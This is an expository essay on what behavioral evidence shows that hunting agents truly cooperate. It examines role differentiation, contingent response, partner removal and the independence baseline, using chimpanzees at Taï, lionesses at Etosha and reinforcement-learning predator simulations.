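# What behavioral evidence shows that learned agents are truly cooperating

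## What separates cooperation from being in the same place

Field biologists and computer scientists both study how agents, meaning animals or programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions, come to work together. A standard case in both fields is a hunt in which two hunters close in on one prey and one of them catches it. The hunters may be chimpanzees in a forest canopy, or two discs on a screen steered by programs that learned to chase. In both cases, an observer has to work out from the movements and the capture whether the hunters worked together.

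When two hunters chase the same prey, their behavior could reflect coordination, co-presence or spurious dependence. Coordination means that the hunters adjust to each other's actions and do better together as a result. For example, one swings wide because the other has taken the direct line. Co-presence means that they pursue the same target in the same place, but each acts as it would alone. Spurious dependence means that their behavior is statistically linked by a shared cause, trend or habit, rather than by one affecting the other. For example, if both veer left whenever the prey does, their tracks will match closely even if neither has noticed the other.

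Co-present hunters usually show some spurious dependence because they are chasing the same animal. An observer who counts captures can mistake co-presence for teamwork, while one who correlates movements can mistake spurious dependence for it. Both mistakes are plausible. In many species that biologists describe as cooperative hunters, according to *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels*, the hunts are best described as "opportunistic, simultaneous individual hunts", with each animal trying to catch the prey for itself.

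### Four levels of group hunting

*Hunting Behavior of Wild Chimpanzees in the Tai National Park* (Boesch and Boesch, 1989) introduced the first graded scale for telling such hunts apart. A hunt counts as a group hunt only if two or more hunters act at the same time against the same prey or group of prey. A chimpanzee that only watches is a bystander, and hunters that go after separate groups of prey in different directions count as solitary. The scale divides group hunts into four levels of increasing organization. The examples below come from Lang and Farine's review of social predators, *A multidimensional framework for studying social predation strategies*, which uses a different scale, so they match these four levels only loosely.

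| Level | What the hunters do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Similar actions on the same prey, unrelated in time or space, though at least two hunters act at once | Nile crocodiles at a river crossing, each seizing passing animals for itself |
| Synchrony | Similar actions, which each hunter tries to time to the others' | African penguins that dip their heads as a signal and then dive for food together |
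| Coordination | Similar actions, which each hunter tries to relate to the others' in both time and space | Predators that advance in a line, herding prey into a dense group and cutting off its escape |
| Collaboration | Different, complementary actions on the same prey | Harris' hawks that switch between chasing and blocking to get prey out of thick vegetation |

Similarity is an odd lowest level for a scale of cooperation, because on its own it is just co-presence. Lang and Farine credit later classifications with fixing this by separating predators that are independently attracted to a common resource from hunters that actively cooperate. Brown bears at a salmon run are a clear example of independent attraction, since they form a crowd but each bear fishes for itself.

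The middle levels have a different weakness because Boesch and Boesch define them by what each hunter "tries" to do, which an observer cannot see. Two chimpanzees that set off at the same moment may be trying to match each other, or they may both have heard the same monkey.

Studies also define coordination differently. For Boesch and Boesch, it is one of four levels. The grouper study reserves "true coordination" for hunts with different roles, which Boesch and Boesch would call collaboration, while *No evidence that lionfish Pterois miles coordinate and reciprocate during hunts* uses the word whenever predators respond in time and space to each other's actions. The broad sense given at the start is closest to the lionfish paper's. It also includes synchrony and collaboration, provided that the hunters adjust to each other and benefit from doing so.

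### Three meanings of cooperation

"Cooperation" is a looser word still, and people who disagree about whether a group cooperated are often using it in different senses.

In evolutionary biology, cooperation usually means behavior that benefits the partner. Boesch and Boesch use the strict version from William Hamilton's 1964 work, in which an animal cooperates only if its behavior improves the survival and reproduction of both itself and the recipient. A second meaning is that each agent adjusts its behavior to what the other does. The most demanding meaning is shared intention, in which the agents have a common goal and each acts to achieve it.

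A hunter that startles a monkey into another hunter's arms benefits that hunter without adjusting to it. Boesch and Boesch describe the opposite case, which they call a paradox. The same elaborate joint hunt might raise success in one population but not in another, so a definition based on outcome would call identical behavior cooperative in one forest and not in the other. They therefore define cooperation by how the hunters act, and add Hamilton's name to the term only where they can show that success increased.

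Shared intention is harder to establish. Albiach-Serrano, in *Hunting roles in chimpanzees?*, points out that two similar behaviors may have different psychological causes. Tsutsui et al., in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained simulated predators that divided the work of chasing and blocking without giving them any explicit means of reasoning about what another agent thinks or wants. A division of labor therefore does not by itself show that agents share a plan.

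Researchers can record movement, timing and success. These measurements provide evidence mainly about mutual adjustment, with some about benefit and little about intention.

### Three criteria, and how each can mislead

Role differentiation means that members of a group do different, complementary parts of one task. The best-known examples are the roles of the Taï chimpanzees and the formations of the Etosha lionesses. Role differentiation is evidence against mere co-presence because a hunter acting as it would alone would presumably go for the prey rather than wait on the escape route while its partner runs. According to the grouper study, a hunter with a role may accept a lower chance of making the catch itself, or a higher risk of injury, than it would have in another role.

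But hunters can appear to have different roles just because of where they start. Suppose two hunters start on opposite sides of a prey, and each runs straight at it. The nearer one looks like a driver and the farther one like a blocker. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, note that even encirclement can arise from simple rules that each hunter follows independently.

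An agent responds contingently when it changes its action because its partner's action changed, with the rest of the situation the same. This is about as close as behavior gets to the definition of mutual adjustment. The difficulty is that in a real chase the rest of the situation never stays the same. When one hunter turns, the prey swerves and the other hunter turns too, but the second hunter may have been following only the prey. Atif and colleagues met this problem in simulation. To learn how two predators coordinated, they measured how much one predator's move told them about the other's, and found that this measure also rises when both predators react to the same situation and neither responds to the other. Statistical tests for influence are designed to exclude such shared causes, but they can still give false positives.

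Partner removal compares an agent's behavior or success with and without a partner. If nothing changes, the partner probably did not matter. A drop in success shows that the partner mattered, but not that the two worked as a team, because the partner may have helped only by making the prey easier to catch. Ian Gilby and other researchers followed 11 adult male chimpanzees at Kanyawara in Uganda for more than a decade and identified two of them as "impact hunters". Gilby explains in Harvard's *Chimpanzees have top guns on hunts* (2008) that these males tend to attack first, which weakens the monkeys' defenses and makes hunting easier for the other chimpanzees. Removing an impact hunter would presumably make the others less successful, even if no chimpanzee ever adjusted its path to another's.

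Partner replacement is a refinement that is easy to carry out with artificial agents. The experimenter swaps the partner for a random, scripted or differently trained one and measures what changes. The number of hunters stays the same, so any loss comes from the change of partner rather than from having one fewer hunter. The test is still not clean, because a random partner is also bad at hunting alone.

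### The independence baseline

Even without teamwork, three hunters should catch prey more often than one hunter would, because the prey has to escape three times. Crediting a group with anything more requires knowing its independence baseline, which is the success it would have if its members acted without affecting one another. Tsutsui et al. compare their simulated predators with this baseline and trace it to Packer and Ruttan's *The Evolution of Cooperative Hunting* (1988).

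The derivation is short. Let *p* be the probability that a lone hunter succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* hunters pursue the same prey, and how one fares has no bearing on how the others fare, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The group succeeds in every other case, since one successful hunter is enough:

group success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

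With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 3 this gives 1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488.

So three hunters that ignore each other will more than double the success rate of one, and the increase from 0.2 to 0.488 is not evidence of teamwork. Each added hunter contributes less than the one before, because its success is more likely to duplicate someone else's. The first adds 0.2, the second 0.16 and the third 0.128. If the three divide a single carcass evenly, each gets about 0.163 of a carcass per hunt, which is less than the 0.2 it could expect alone, even though the group succeeds more often.

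If the three hunters succeed 60% of the time, well above the 0.488 expected of independent hunters, they are affecting each other's success, but they may not be coordinating. A second hunter may simply confuse the prey. *Behavioural response of prey to repeated attacks by non-coordinating predators* (Mohapatra and Mahapatra, 2025) simulated a group of 506 prey attacked by one predator, and then by two that hunted without coordinating. Two predators with no effect on each other's hunting should need about half as long as one. The lone predator always took more than twice as long as the pair to catch any given fraction of the prey, and nearly three times as long for much of the run when the prey aligned their movements only weakly. With two predators, fleeing groups of prey ran into each other and lost their common direction, and prey escaping one attacker could move toward the other. The simulation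 measured time to capture rather than success per hunt, so its results can't be used directly in the formula, but they show that predators with no way of working together can do better than independence predicts.

Falling short of the baseline is just as inconclusive, partly because the baseline may count animals that aren't really hunting. MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, observed wolves in Yellowstone and found that success leveled off beyond four hunters. They found little sign that inept wolves were hindering the others, and concluded that individuals in larger groups were holding back effort while staying close enough to share the kill. For a hypothetical pack of six wolves, each with *p* = 0.2, the baseline is 0.738. If only three of them really hunt, and they coordinate well enough to reach 0.6, they beat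 the three-wolf baseline of 0.488, but the pack still appears to fail the test.

The value of *p* can also mislead. Suppose half of all prey are impossible to catch and a lone hunter catches the other half 40% of the time. Its average success rate is still 0.2, but three independent hunters will now succeed in only 39% of hunts, because extra hunters don't help with the impossible prey. A group that succeeds in 45% of hunts has done better than independent hunters would, but it falls short of the 49% that the formula predicts from the average. Animals may also choose easier prey when they hunt alone, which inflates *p*. The baseline is a useful check, but beating it or falling short of it doesn't settle whether the animals cooperated.

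### Agents that learn, and what their reward leaves open

Experimenters can test artificial agents in ways that are impossible with wild lions, such as replaying the same moment with a different partner. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that such an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It may be a table with an entry for every situation, or a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and finds itself in a new situation. Over many episodes, it learns which actions lead to the most reward in the long run. In the simulation by Tsutsui et al., a predator gains a point for touching the prey and loses one for leaving the play area. Each predator learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment.

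A training run is one complete training of a set of agents from a given random start. Different runs of the same program can produce different habits, so one good team is weak evidence, and Atif and colleagues trained ten teams for each of their main conditions. Runs also matter for partner replacement, because agents from the same run have had the chance to adapt to each other, while a partner from another run may be just as skilled but has not had that chance.

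Researchers commonly judge a team by its total reward, but a high total does not show that the agents are cooperating. In a predator-prey task, the prey may be slow, or one predator may be doing all the work. If every predator is rewarded for any catch, an agent that stood still beside a good hunter would also earn a high reward. A low total does not show that coordination is missing either. Atif and colleagues observe that performance alone cannot separate a team that fails to coordinate from one that is simply worse at the task.

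Measuring agents' moves instead of their score does not necessarily show whether they are cooperating. On the larger of their two grids, Atif and colleagues compared predators that chose randomly between equally good actions with predators that always chose the first one listed, a step to the right. The predators that always chose the first action moved more alike, but by the study's other measures they were not coordinating at all.

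## Chimpanzees hunting monkeys in the Taï forest

The case that chimpanzees cooperate when hunting in the Taï forest, in Côte d'Ivoire, starts from the observation that several hunters go after the same monkeys and do different things. Similar movement would not be enough, since programs on a grid can move alike without coordinating. The chimpanzees' usual prey is the red colobus, which lives 40 to 50 meters up in the trees. A chimpanzee is four or five times as heavy, so a colobus can escape by sitting on a branch too thin to hold its pursuer. A lone chimpanzee has some chance of cornering a monkey where the canopy has gaps, but the canopy at Taï is continuous, so a monkey chased from one side can usually leave by another.

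### How Boesch and Boesch recorded hunts

Christophe and Hedwige Boesch began following the Taï chimpanzees in 1979, without using food to tame them. They could not stay with the males throughout a hunt until March 1984, so the detailed figures in their 1989 paper come from the 100 hunts they observed between then and May 1986. Visibility on the ground was 20 meters at best. Christophe Boesch recorded all the hunting and counted a chimpanzee as a hunter once it had climbed to the monkeys' height and turned toward them.

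Boesch and Boesch then classified each hunt by the highest of their four levels of organization that it reached at any point. A single complementary move was therefore enough to make a hunt "collaborative", whatever the other hunters did. By this rule, 49 of 72 group hunts (68%) were collaborative. *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch 2002) uses a longer run of data and reports 211 of 274 group hunts (77%) as collaborative. The paper's text gives 77% as the share of all hunts, but including the 52 solitary hunts lowers it to 65%. In Tanzania, only 6 of 31 group hunts at Gombe and none of 37 at Mahale were collaborative.

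The 2002 paper also breaks hunts down into individual moves, covering 1,402 moves that males made in 248 hunts between 1987 and 1995. Boesch reports shares for the other three roles, and the blocker's share below is the remainder.

| Role | What the observer sees | Share of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Follows the monkeys in one direction without trying to catch up | 40% |
| Chaser | Moves quickly after the monkeys and tries to catch one | 27% |
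| Ambusher | Waits, hard to see, in a place no monkey has reached, and rushes at the first to enter his tree | 21% |
| Blocker | Places himself in a tree so as to block the monkeys' way | 12% |

Every male played all four roles at one time or another, so these are jobs within a hunt, not lifelong specialties. The role definitions also depend partly on judgment. An observer can see that a chimpanzee is following some monkeys without gaining on them, but has to judge whether it is trying to.

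Boesch also graded how far ahead a hunter seemed to think. In a half anticipation, the hunter picks the right tree but waits at its foot until the monkeys arrive. In a full anticipation, he climbs it before any monkey enters. In a double anticipation, he accounts for how another hunter's next move will redirect the monkeys.

Males start hunting at about 10, mostly as drivers. Ambushes were much more common among older males (a rank correlation of 0.85 with age, across 13 males). Twenty-year-olds still sometimes chose a tree that no monkey came to, and only males over 30 routinely made full anticipations. Boesch concludes from this that the hardest roles take about 20 years to learn. However, he compared males of different ages over a shorter period rather than following any male for 20 years, and his findings on the oldest males come from very few animals.

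### Did larger groups do better?

The 1989 paper reports the success of 80 hunts by number of hunters. The table compares those results with the independence baseline, where *p* is the lone hunters' success rate of one in six.

| Hunters | Successful hunts | Expected if independent | Collaborative hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 (17%) | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 11 (9%) | 31% | 27% |
| 3 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 42% | 43% |
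| 4 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 52% | 71% |
| 5 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 60% | 84% |
| 6 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 67% | 100% |
| 7 or more | 6 of 7 (86%) | 72% or more | 100% |

Larger groups succeeded more often, and Boesch and Boesch take this as evidence that the hunts were cooperative in Hamilton's sense. But across all the group hunts, the chimpanzees had 36 successes, no better than the roughly 39 that the baseline predicts for hunters who ignore one another.

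I wouldn't be a fair test, however, to hold them to that.

The value of *p* comes from a single catch, which was lucky because the colobus had fallen into the lower canopy while struggling with other colobus. If the true rate for lone hunters were one in ten, the baseline would predict only 26 successes. Lone hunters also may not be trying to make a catch. According to Boesch and Boesch, a chimpanzee that starts alone follows the monkeys slowly, sometimes giving the bark of a hunter about to make a catch, and normally stops if nobody joins in.

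Newer data from two other Taï communities appear to support cooperation better. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, recorded 143 hunts. Single hunters succeeded 16% of the time and groups 61%. The groups averaged about 3.4 hunters, who would succeed roughly 45% of the time if each hunted independently at the lone rate. But only about 20 of the hunts were solitary, and a true lone rate of 25% would be enough to explain the groups' success without cooperation. The study did not record roles or test whether hunters coordinated their movements, so it does not check Boesch's account of what happens inside a hunt.

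### From roles to cooperation

Boesch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hunters pursuing the same monkeys do different things that fit together. Drivers keep the monkeys moving, blockers close the side exits and an ambusher waits ahead.
2. Some of this makes little sense for a hunter seeking its own catch, since a driver does not try to catch anything.
3. An ambusher must predict where the monkeys will go. That depends on what the other hunters do, so he has to take them into account.
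4. Hunters who make the decisive moves get more meat even when another chimpanzee makes the catch, so helping pays.

If all four hold, the hunters are coordinating.

The chimpanzees probably do make different moves, although the evidence depends on what one man could see in a dark forest. It is less clear whether they intend those moves to fit together. Collaboration rose from 27% of hunts by pairs to every classified hunt by six or more, which could mean that larger groups organize themselves better. But we would expect the same rise if chimpanzees scattered through the canopy at random, because a larger group is more likely to have at least one member in the monkeys' path.

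The driver's behavior is the hardest to explain as selfish, if he really is holding back from trying to catch a monkey himself. But the youngest hunters drive most. Driving made up 70% of the contributions of one young male, Marius, and 60% of those of another, Ali. A young male who is still afraid of adult colobus, and too slow to catch one, might look much the same as one who is holding back.

Ambushers seem to be very accurate, since Boesch judged only four of 262 anticipations to be wrong. He may have undercounted the errors, because an observer can easily miss an ambush if no monkey comes to the tree. More importantly, half and full anticipations show that a chimpanzee can predict what monkeys will do. Only double anticipations directly concern a partner, and Boesch reports seeing just eight, five of them by one male, Brutus. His table of meat shares, however, lists 17 double anticipations.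 He thinks he missed others because the forest hid so much.

The evidence on meat only partly supports the argument. Boesch measured how long each chimpanzee ate after a successful hunt. Captors ate for 59 minutes on average. Ambushers who made a full anticipation but no catch ate for 45 minutes, compared with 27 for those who made a half anticipation. Drivers and chasers who made no catch ate for 24 minutes, slightly less than the bystanders' 28. So the group may reward a good ambush, but it doesn't seem to reward drivers.

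Ambushers might also get more meat because they are closer to the kill, or because they are older and more dominant. Boesch replies that dominant males at Taï rarely steal meat, and that the chimpanzees scream and crowd around the captor for several minutes before much eating begins, which gives the others time to arrive. Wood and Gilby (2023), in *From Pan to Man the Hunter*, a chapter that dates from 2017, call the evidence that hunters are rewarded for taking part weak, and suggest that keen hunters may simply want meat more. Samuni and colleagues tested that idea. Among chimpanzees that begged, 97% of hunters and 70% of bystanders got a share, but the hunters didn't beg for longer or pester the meat's owner more. Hunters didn't have a head start either, because bystanders usually follow from the ground and often reach the meat first.

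Captive chimpanzees gave a different result. In *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* (John, Duguid and colleagues, 2019), groups of three obtained food that one animal could monopolize. How much the others got depended mainly on how close they were when the "captor" took the food, and whether they had helped made no difference. The Taï result is more relevant to hunting at Taï, but it supports a reward for taking part and doesn't show that any chimpanzee adjusted to a partner during the chase.

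### Every chimpanzee for himself

Gilby, Eberly and Wrangham (2008), in *Economic Profitability of Social Predation Among Wild Chimpanzees*, studied hunting at Kanyawara, in Uganda, and found "no evidence of collaboration". In their account, each hunter is after its own monkey. Impact hunters make hunting easier for the others because the colobus males mob the first chimpanzee to climb. ASU News' *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015) sums up the idea as "every chimpanzee for himself". The hunters benefit one another by accident, and none has to watch what the others do.

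On this reading, a blocker at Taï is a chimpanzee who has learned where fleeing monkeys tend to go and waits there for one. Twenty years of practice also fits this reading, because he has a lot to learn about monkeys. He would appear to respond to the driver even if he were responding only to the monkeys.

The Kanyawara account applies less well at Taï, where colobus often mob the chimpanzees but stopped only two of 68 hunts by doing so. At Gombe, chimpanzees fled from 16 of 19 colobus attacks. Hunters at Taï therefore need a companion less to absorb the monkeys' aggression, although extra hunters could still help by cutting off escape routes or causing panic. Boesch also expects less teamwork at Gombe, where the trees are only about 15 meters high and lone hunters succeed in half their attempts, usually within four minutes. Boesch, Boesch and Vigilant (2006), in *Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees*,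 found that Taï hunters in groups of three to five gained more than bystanders, while hunters at Gombe generally did not. The Kanyawara and Taï accounts could each be right about the chimpanzees observed at those sites.

To decide between the two readings at Taï, an observer would need to see a partner change course while the monkeys held theirs. Only a hunter who was following his partner would move before the monkeys turned. It would also help to see whether hunters regularly give up the best position for making their own catch to close a gap for the group, since that would be hard to describe as selfish. Double anticipation comes closest to this evidence, but eight cases recorded by one observer are too few to settle the question.

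The strongest evidence that ambushing serves the group comes from Boesch's own data, though it isn't decisive. If ambushers were out for themselves, two decades of learning where to wait should bring them more catches. Yet Boesch found practically no correlation between ambushing and making the capture (−0.02). Good ambushers instead got a larger share of meat that others had caught. But time spent hunting and number of moves didn't predict captures either, so the measure may be too coarse to detect an advantage even if one exists.

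### When the keenest hunters are missing

At Kanyawara, two male "impact hunters" were present at some encounters with monkeys and absent from others, which provided a natural version of partner removal. *When cooperation begets cooperation* (McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues, 2015) reports that hunts became more likely as more males were present, rising from under 5% of encounters when two males were present to about 40% with ten. Gilby and colleagues found that hunting depended on whether either impact hunter was there, and that hunts rarely occurred without them. Individual hunting rates did not add up as the independence formula would predict, with each male adding his own chance of starting a hunt. One impact hunter was the alpha male, but the other was neither high-ranking nor physically remarkable.

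A follow-up, *Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting* (2015), drew on 70 years of data from three communities, Kanyawara and two at Gombe. It defined an impact hunter as a male who hunted unusually often for his age and whose presence made a group hunt more likely when the party met colobus. Five males in two communities qualified, and they were the first to hunt more often than expected by chance. Hunting rates fell in one community after the impact hunter FG died, and in the other after MS stopped hunting often. The third community, which was smaller, had no impact hunters.

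Something similar happened at Taï. The success rate of hunts there rose to 100% in June 1985 and stayed at that level for six months. The only change that Boesch and Boesch could find was that a young male called Snoopy had become strong and exceptionally persistent. The others would wait for him to restart a stalled hunt. He did not hunt in February 1986, and their figures imply about four successes in 12 hunts that month, compared with 33 in 37 during the rest of that year's observations. The contrast is large, but it concerns one male, and Boesch and Boesch looked for an explanation only after the success rate had changed.

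All of these cases show that a particular partner mattered, but they provide much less evidence about coordination. The Kanyawara and Gombe studies mainly measured whether a hunt took place, not how the hunters moved.

Natural absences are also weaker evidence than an experiment. Keen hunters may join a party on days when conditions already favor hunting, and a death can disrupt a community in many ways besides removing a hunter. Also, if researchers pick out males because they hunted a lot in some period, hunting will tend to decline afterward even if those males had no influence on others.

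An experimenter could remove the impact hunter on randomly chosen days, return him afterward, and remove an ordinary male on other days for comparison. McAuliffe and colleagues show why the comparison matters with a study of ants moving their nests. When researchers removed the few workers that did most of the carrying, the move took much longer. But they did not run a control removing the same number of ordinary workers, so they could not tell how much of the delay came simply from having fewer ants. None of the chimpanzee studies discussed here removed a hunter experimentally, and McAuliffe and colleagues mention no such experiment in their account of chimpanzee hunting. Removing a wild adult male for an experiment would be hard to justify.

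### Do the hunters share a goal?

Boesch treats collaboration as a sign that the hunters understand each other, and don't just adjust to one another. He argues that an ambusher needs to know what the other hunters can see and do, and how they will react. But a chimpanzee could learn from experience that monkeys come toward him when another male climbs a certain tree, without any idea of what that male wants.

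About half of the hunts in the 1989 data followed a silent search, in which the chimpanzees moved close together in single file and stopped to look up into the trees. Samuni and colleagues found that after a failed first hunt, chimpanzees tried again on 86% of days with such a search, against 10% of days without one. They suggest that the animals have a common, planned goal, but shared hunger for meat would produce the same persistence. The researchers also could not tell whether searching together raised the chimpanzees' motivation or only reflected it. *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* gives another reason for caution, because it reports that groupers also signal to start joint hunts and suggests that Taï may differ from other chimpanzee sites in its ecology and not in the animals' minds.

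Some philosophers of action have proposed a middle ground between fully joint action, in which the partners share an intention and each knows that the others share it, and merely parallel action. In the middle case, each hunter wants meat for himself but relies on the others' efforts to help him get it, and adjusts his own part to suit theirs. He needs no agreement with them and no concept of "our" hunt. This seems the most natural description of a Taï ambusher if Boesch is right about double anticipation. Otherwise, parallel action is enough to explain most of what Boesch saw.

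## Lionesses hunting in Etosha and the Serengeti

An observer needs to see both hunters to tell whether one is following the other, and the forest at Taï often made that impossible. Lions on an open plain are easier to watch. Stander (1992), in *Cooperative hunting in lions*, followed four prides in Etosha National Park, Namibia, between May 1984 and July 1988. He could tell most of the lions apart by brands on their legs. They hunted almost entirely at night, and he watched from a vehicle 20 to 100 meters away with night-vision equipment or a red-filtered spotlight. He recorded where lionesses stood in 486 hunts, and one pair hunted without other lions often enough for him to test whether each one's position depended on the other's.

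Stander counted a hunt as cooperative if every lioness in the group stared alertly at the prey and they then approached it in different ways. Some might walk straight at the prey or stay where they were, while others circled around it. He left out solitary hunts and hunts in which every lioness went straight at the prey.

### Wings and centres

Stander noted where each lioness was when the first one charged or the prey fled, and gave that position one of seven letters. The letters run in an arc around the prey from A on the far left to G on the far right, with D nearest to where the lionesses started. He called A and B the left wing, C to E the centre, and F and G the right wing. By his rough estimates, lionesses on the wings stalked an average of 320 metres and those in the centre 30.

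Usually a wing charged first and the centres caught prey that ran toward them. In the Okondeka pride, which supplied 398 of the hunts, the lionesses that Stander classed as wings started 66 of 94 attacks. The centres made 29 of their 34 captures from ambush, seizing prey that was fleeing another lioness. The wings made 24 of their 36 captures by running down prey they had charged themselves.

Most lionesses had a preferred role. Stander gives figures for 12 adults, and each was in her usual category, wing or centre, in 68% to 91% of her hunts. He saw similar preferences in all four prides, although he had only about 80 hunts from the three smaller samples combined. He excluded hunts in which every lioness did the same thing, which guaranteed some difference in roles in the remaining hunts but can't explain why the same lioness was repeatedly on the left.

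Consistency is still weak evidence of cooperation, since a lioness that always goes left doesn't need to know where the others are. Build may also explain some of the preferences. The centres averaged 143 kg, compared with 131 kg for the wings, and had deeper chests. A heavy lioness may do best by lying in wait and a lighter one by running, regardless of which other lionesses are there.

Neither the wing nor the centre position seems to have been a sacrifice. In the hunts for which Stander recorded each Okondeka lioness's position, wings and centres both made a capture about 7% of the time. That figure uses the 36 wing captures in his table, but his text gives 26, which would lower the wings' rate to 5%. A wing at Etosha apparently gave up little or nothing, unlike a driver at Taï, who is puzzling because he seems to pass up his own chance of a catch.

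When more than half of the Okondeka lionesses were in their preferred positions, 17% of 337 hunts succeeded, compared with 7% of 61 hunts otherwise. The 7% represents only about four successful hunts, but Stander found that the difference remained after he allowed for group size. Even so, good positioning may not have caused the higher success rate. Stander recorded positions when the prey fled or a lioness charged. If the prey fled before the wings had circled around, the hunt would probably fail and would also be recorded as one with lionesses out of position.

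### Lionesses 34 and 39

The best evidence that the lionesses adjusted to each other comes from 145 hunts by just two members of the Okondeka pride. Lioness 34 usually took the left wing and lioness 39 the centre. The table, condensed from Stander's, shows where 39 was for each position 34 took.

| Position of 34 | Hunts | 39 in B or C | 39 in D | 39 in E | 39 in F or G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
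| A (far left) | 47 | 0 | 34 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 56 | 0 | 17 | 35 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G (far right) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Lioness 34 was left of position D in 116 hunts and on the right in the other 29, and lioness 39 was never on the same side as her. Fixed habits can't produce this pattern, because if each lioness just had her own favorite places, 39 would have been in D or E about as often whichever side 34 was on.

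On the left, 39's position also varied with 34's. When 34 went all the way around to A, 39 usually stayed at D, but when 34 stopped at B, 39 was usually farther over, at E. Stander suggests that the two were trying to keep the prey directly between them. If either charged, the prey might then run toward the other.

The exclusion of straight-line hunts doesn't explain the result either. A hunt in which lioness 34 circled to A and lioness 39 walked up to C would have counted as cooperative, and there were none. Most shared causes, such as a preference for approaching from downwind, would also tend to put both lionesses on the same side. A shared cause could send them to opposite sides only if they reacted to it differently, for example if one circled upwind while the other waited downwind. This is possible, but Stander reports nothing to suggest it.

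A simpler explanation is that the lionesses were already side by side when they saw the prey. If the one on the left went left and the other went right or stayed put, they would end up on opposite sides without either watching the other. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know where each lioness started and which moved first. Stander published only the final positions, although he filmed 123 of the 486 hunts. Newer GPS collars that record positions at short intervals could help, and researchers on the University of Konstanz's lion project, *Cooperation in collective action*, are using them to study how much hunting lions actively coordinate.

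Even so, this is much better evidence of adjustment than Boesch's eight double anticipations, because it covers 145 hunts by the same two animals and the pattern has no exceptions.

### When lioness 34 was absent

Stander compared lioness 40's positions in 89 hunts, some with lioness 34 in the group and some without, which makes this a natural case of partner removal. Lioness 40 hunted on the right when 34 was there, usually on the left wing, but was more often on the left when 34 was absent. The share of hunts in which 40 was at or to the left of a given point along the arc differed by as much as 59 percentage points between the two sets of hunts.

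At Kanyawara, the absences of the impact hunters mainly showed their effect on whether a hunt took place. The comparison here is closer to what we want to know because it shows what the remaining hunter did differently. This adjustment doesn't require much intelligence. A lioness could follow a rule as simple as "go left unless 34 is there" and still be adjusting to her partner.

However, nobody assigned 34's absences at random. She may have been away in particular seasons, or when the group was small or the prey was different. Stander also pooled hunts with various other companions. Lionesses 46 and 49 both preferred the right wing, and if they were present more often when 34 was away, they may have pushed 40 to the left. In that case, 40 would still be responding to her companions, but not to the one Stander identified.

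Lioness 73, whom Stander watched hunt between the ages of 18 and 30 months, did not show this dependence. She preferred the wings, especially the right. Her positions had no significant relationship to those of her mother (lioness 4, a centre) or lionesses 27 and 46 in 70 hunts where all four were present. Young lionesses may have to learn to take account of the others, but evidence from one animal isn't enough to establish that.

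The negative result suggests that Stander's way of recording hunts did not automatically create dependence, but it is a weak check. Lioness 73 was hunting in groups of at least four, where each partner affects the available space less than in a pair. The relationship to her mother's positions was also close to significant. A pattern that strong would turn up by chance a little less than one time in ten, so she may have been responding to her mother too weakly for the test to detect.

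Lionesses can also adjust to a particular companion when defending territory. Palmer, Borrego and Packer describe the evidence in their chapter of *Social Strategies of Carnivorous Mammalian Predators*, edited by Srinivasan and Würsig (2023). Some lionesses tend to lead when a pride confronts intruders, and others hang back. In experiments that simulated intruders, the leaders approached more slowly and looked behind them more often if their companion was a known laggard. Although this evidence doesn't come from hunting, it makes it easier to believe that lioness 39 was keeping track of lioness 34.

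### Did the groups beat independent hunters?

Stander reports that single lionesses succeeded in only 2.3% of hunts for large or fast prey. Groups at Etosha averaged 3.6 lionesses. By the baseline formula, four lionesses hunting independently at the single-lioness rate would succeed in 1 − 0.977⁴ of hunts, or about 9%. Stander reports that cooperative hunts succeeded 27% of the time, about three times the baseline.

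This evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the 2.3% success rate for solitary hunts doesn't fit the number of solitary hunts. Stander reports that 1% of all hunts were solitary. His companion paper, *Foraging dynamics of lions in a semi-arid environment* (1992), covers 920 attempts to capture prey, and 1% of that is about nine. A single catch in nine hunts would give a success rate of 11%, and the smallest sample that gives 2.3% is one success in 43 hunts. Either the two percentages come from different sets of hunts or one of them is wrong.

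Even one success in 43 would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true success rate for a lone lioness were about 7.6%, four hunting independently would succeed 27% of the time. At that rate, lone hunters would still make no more than one catch in 43 attempts about 15% of the time, and they would catch nothing in nine attempts nearly half the time.

The 27% success rate is also hard to reconcile with the preference figures. It would mean about 131 successes in the 486 cooperative hunts, but the preference figures imply only about 62 successes in the 398 Okondeka hunts. The other 88 hunts would then need a success rate of nearly 80%, which is not believable for these lions, so the 27% presumably also comes from a different set of hunts. The lion chapter in Srinivasan and Würsig seems to misread Stander's paper when it gives cooperative hunters at Etosha a success rate of 73%. In the paper, 73%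 is the share of captures that lionesses made from ambush during successful cooperative hunts on large or fast prey.

Comparing groups with groups would be better. The hunts that Stander left out, which were solitary or had every lioness going straight at the prey, succeeded 14% of the time, about half the rate he gives for cooperative hunts. If few of them were solitary, these rates mostly compare groups that spread out with groups that did not. Stander and Albon (1993), in *Hunting success of lions in a semi-arid environment*, found that coordinated stalking was still associated with greater success after they accounted for group size, prey species, terrain and time of day. Early flight remains a problem, because a group cannot spread out if its prey bolts at once. But I would put more weight on this comparison than on the one with lone lionesses.

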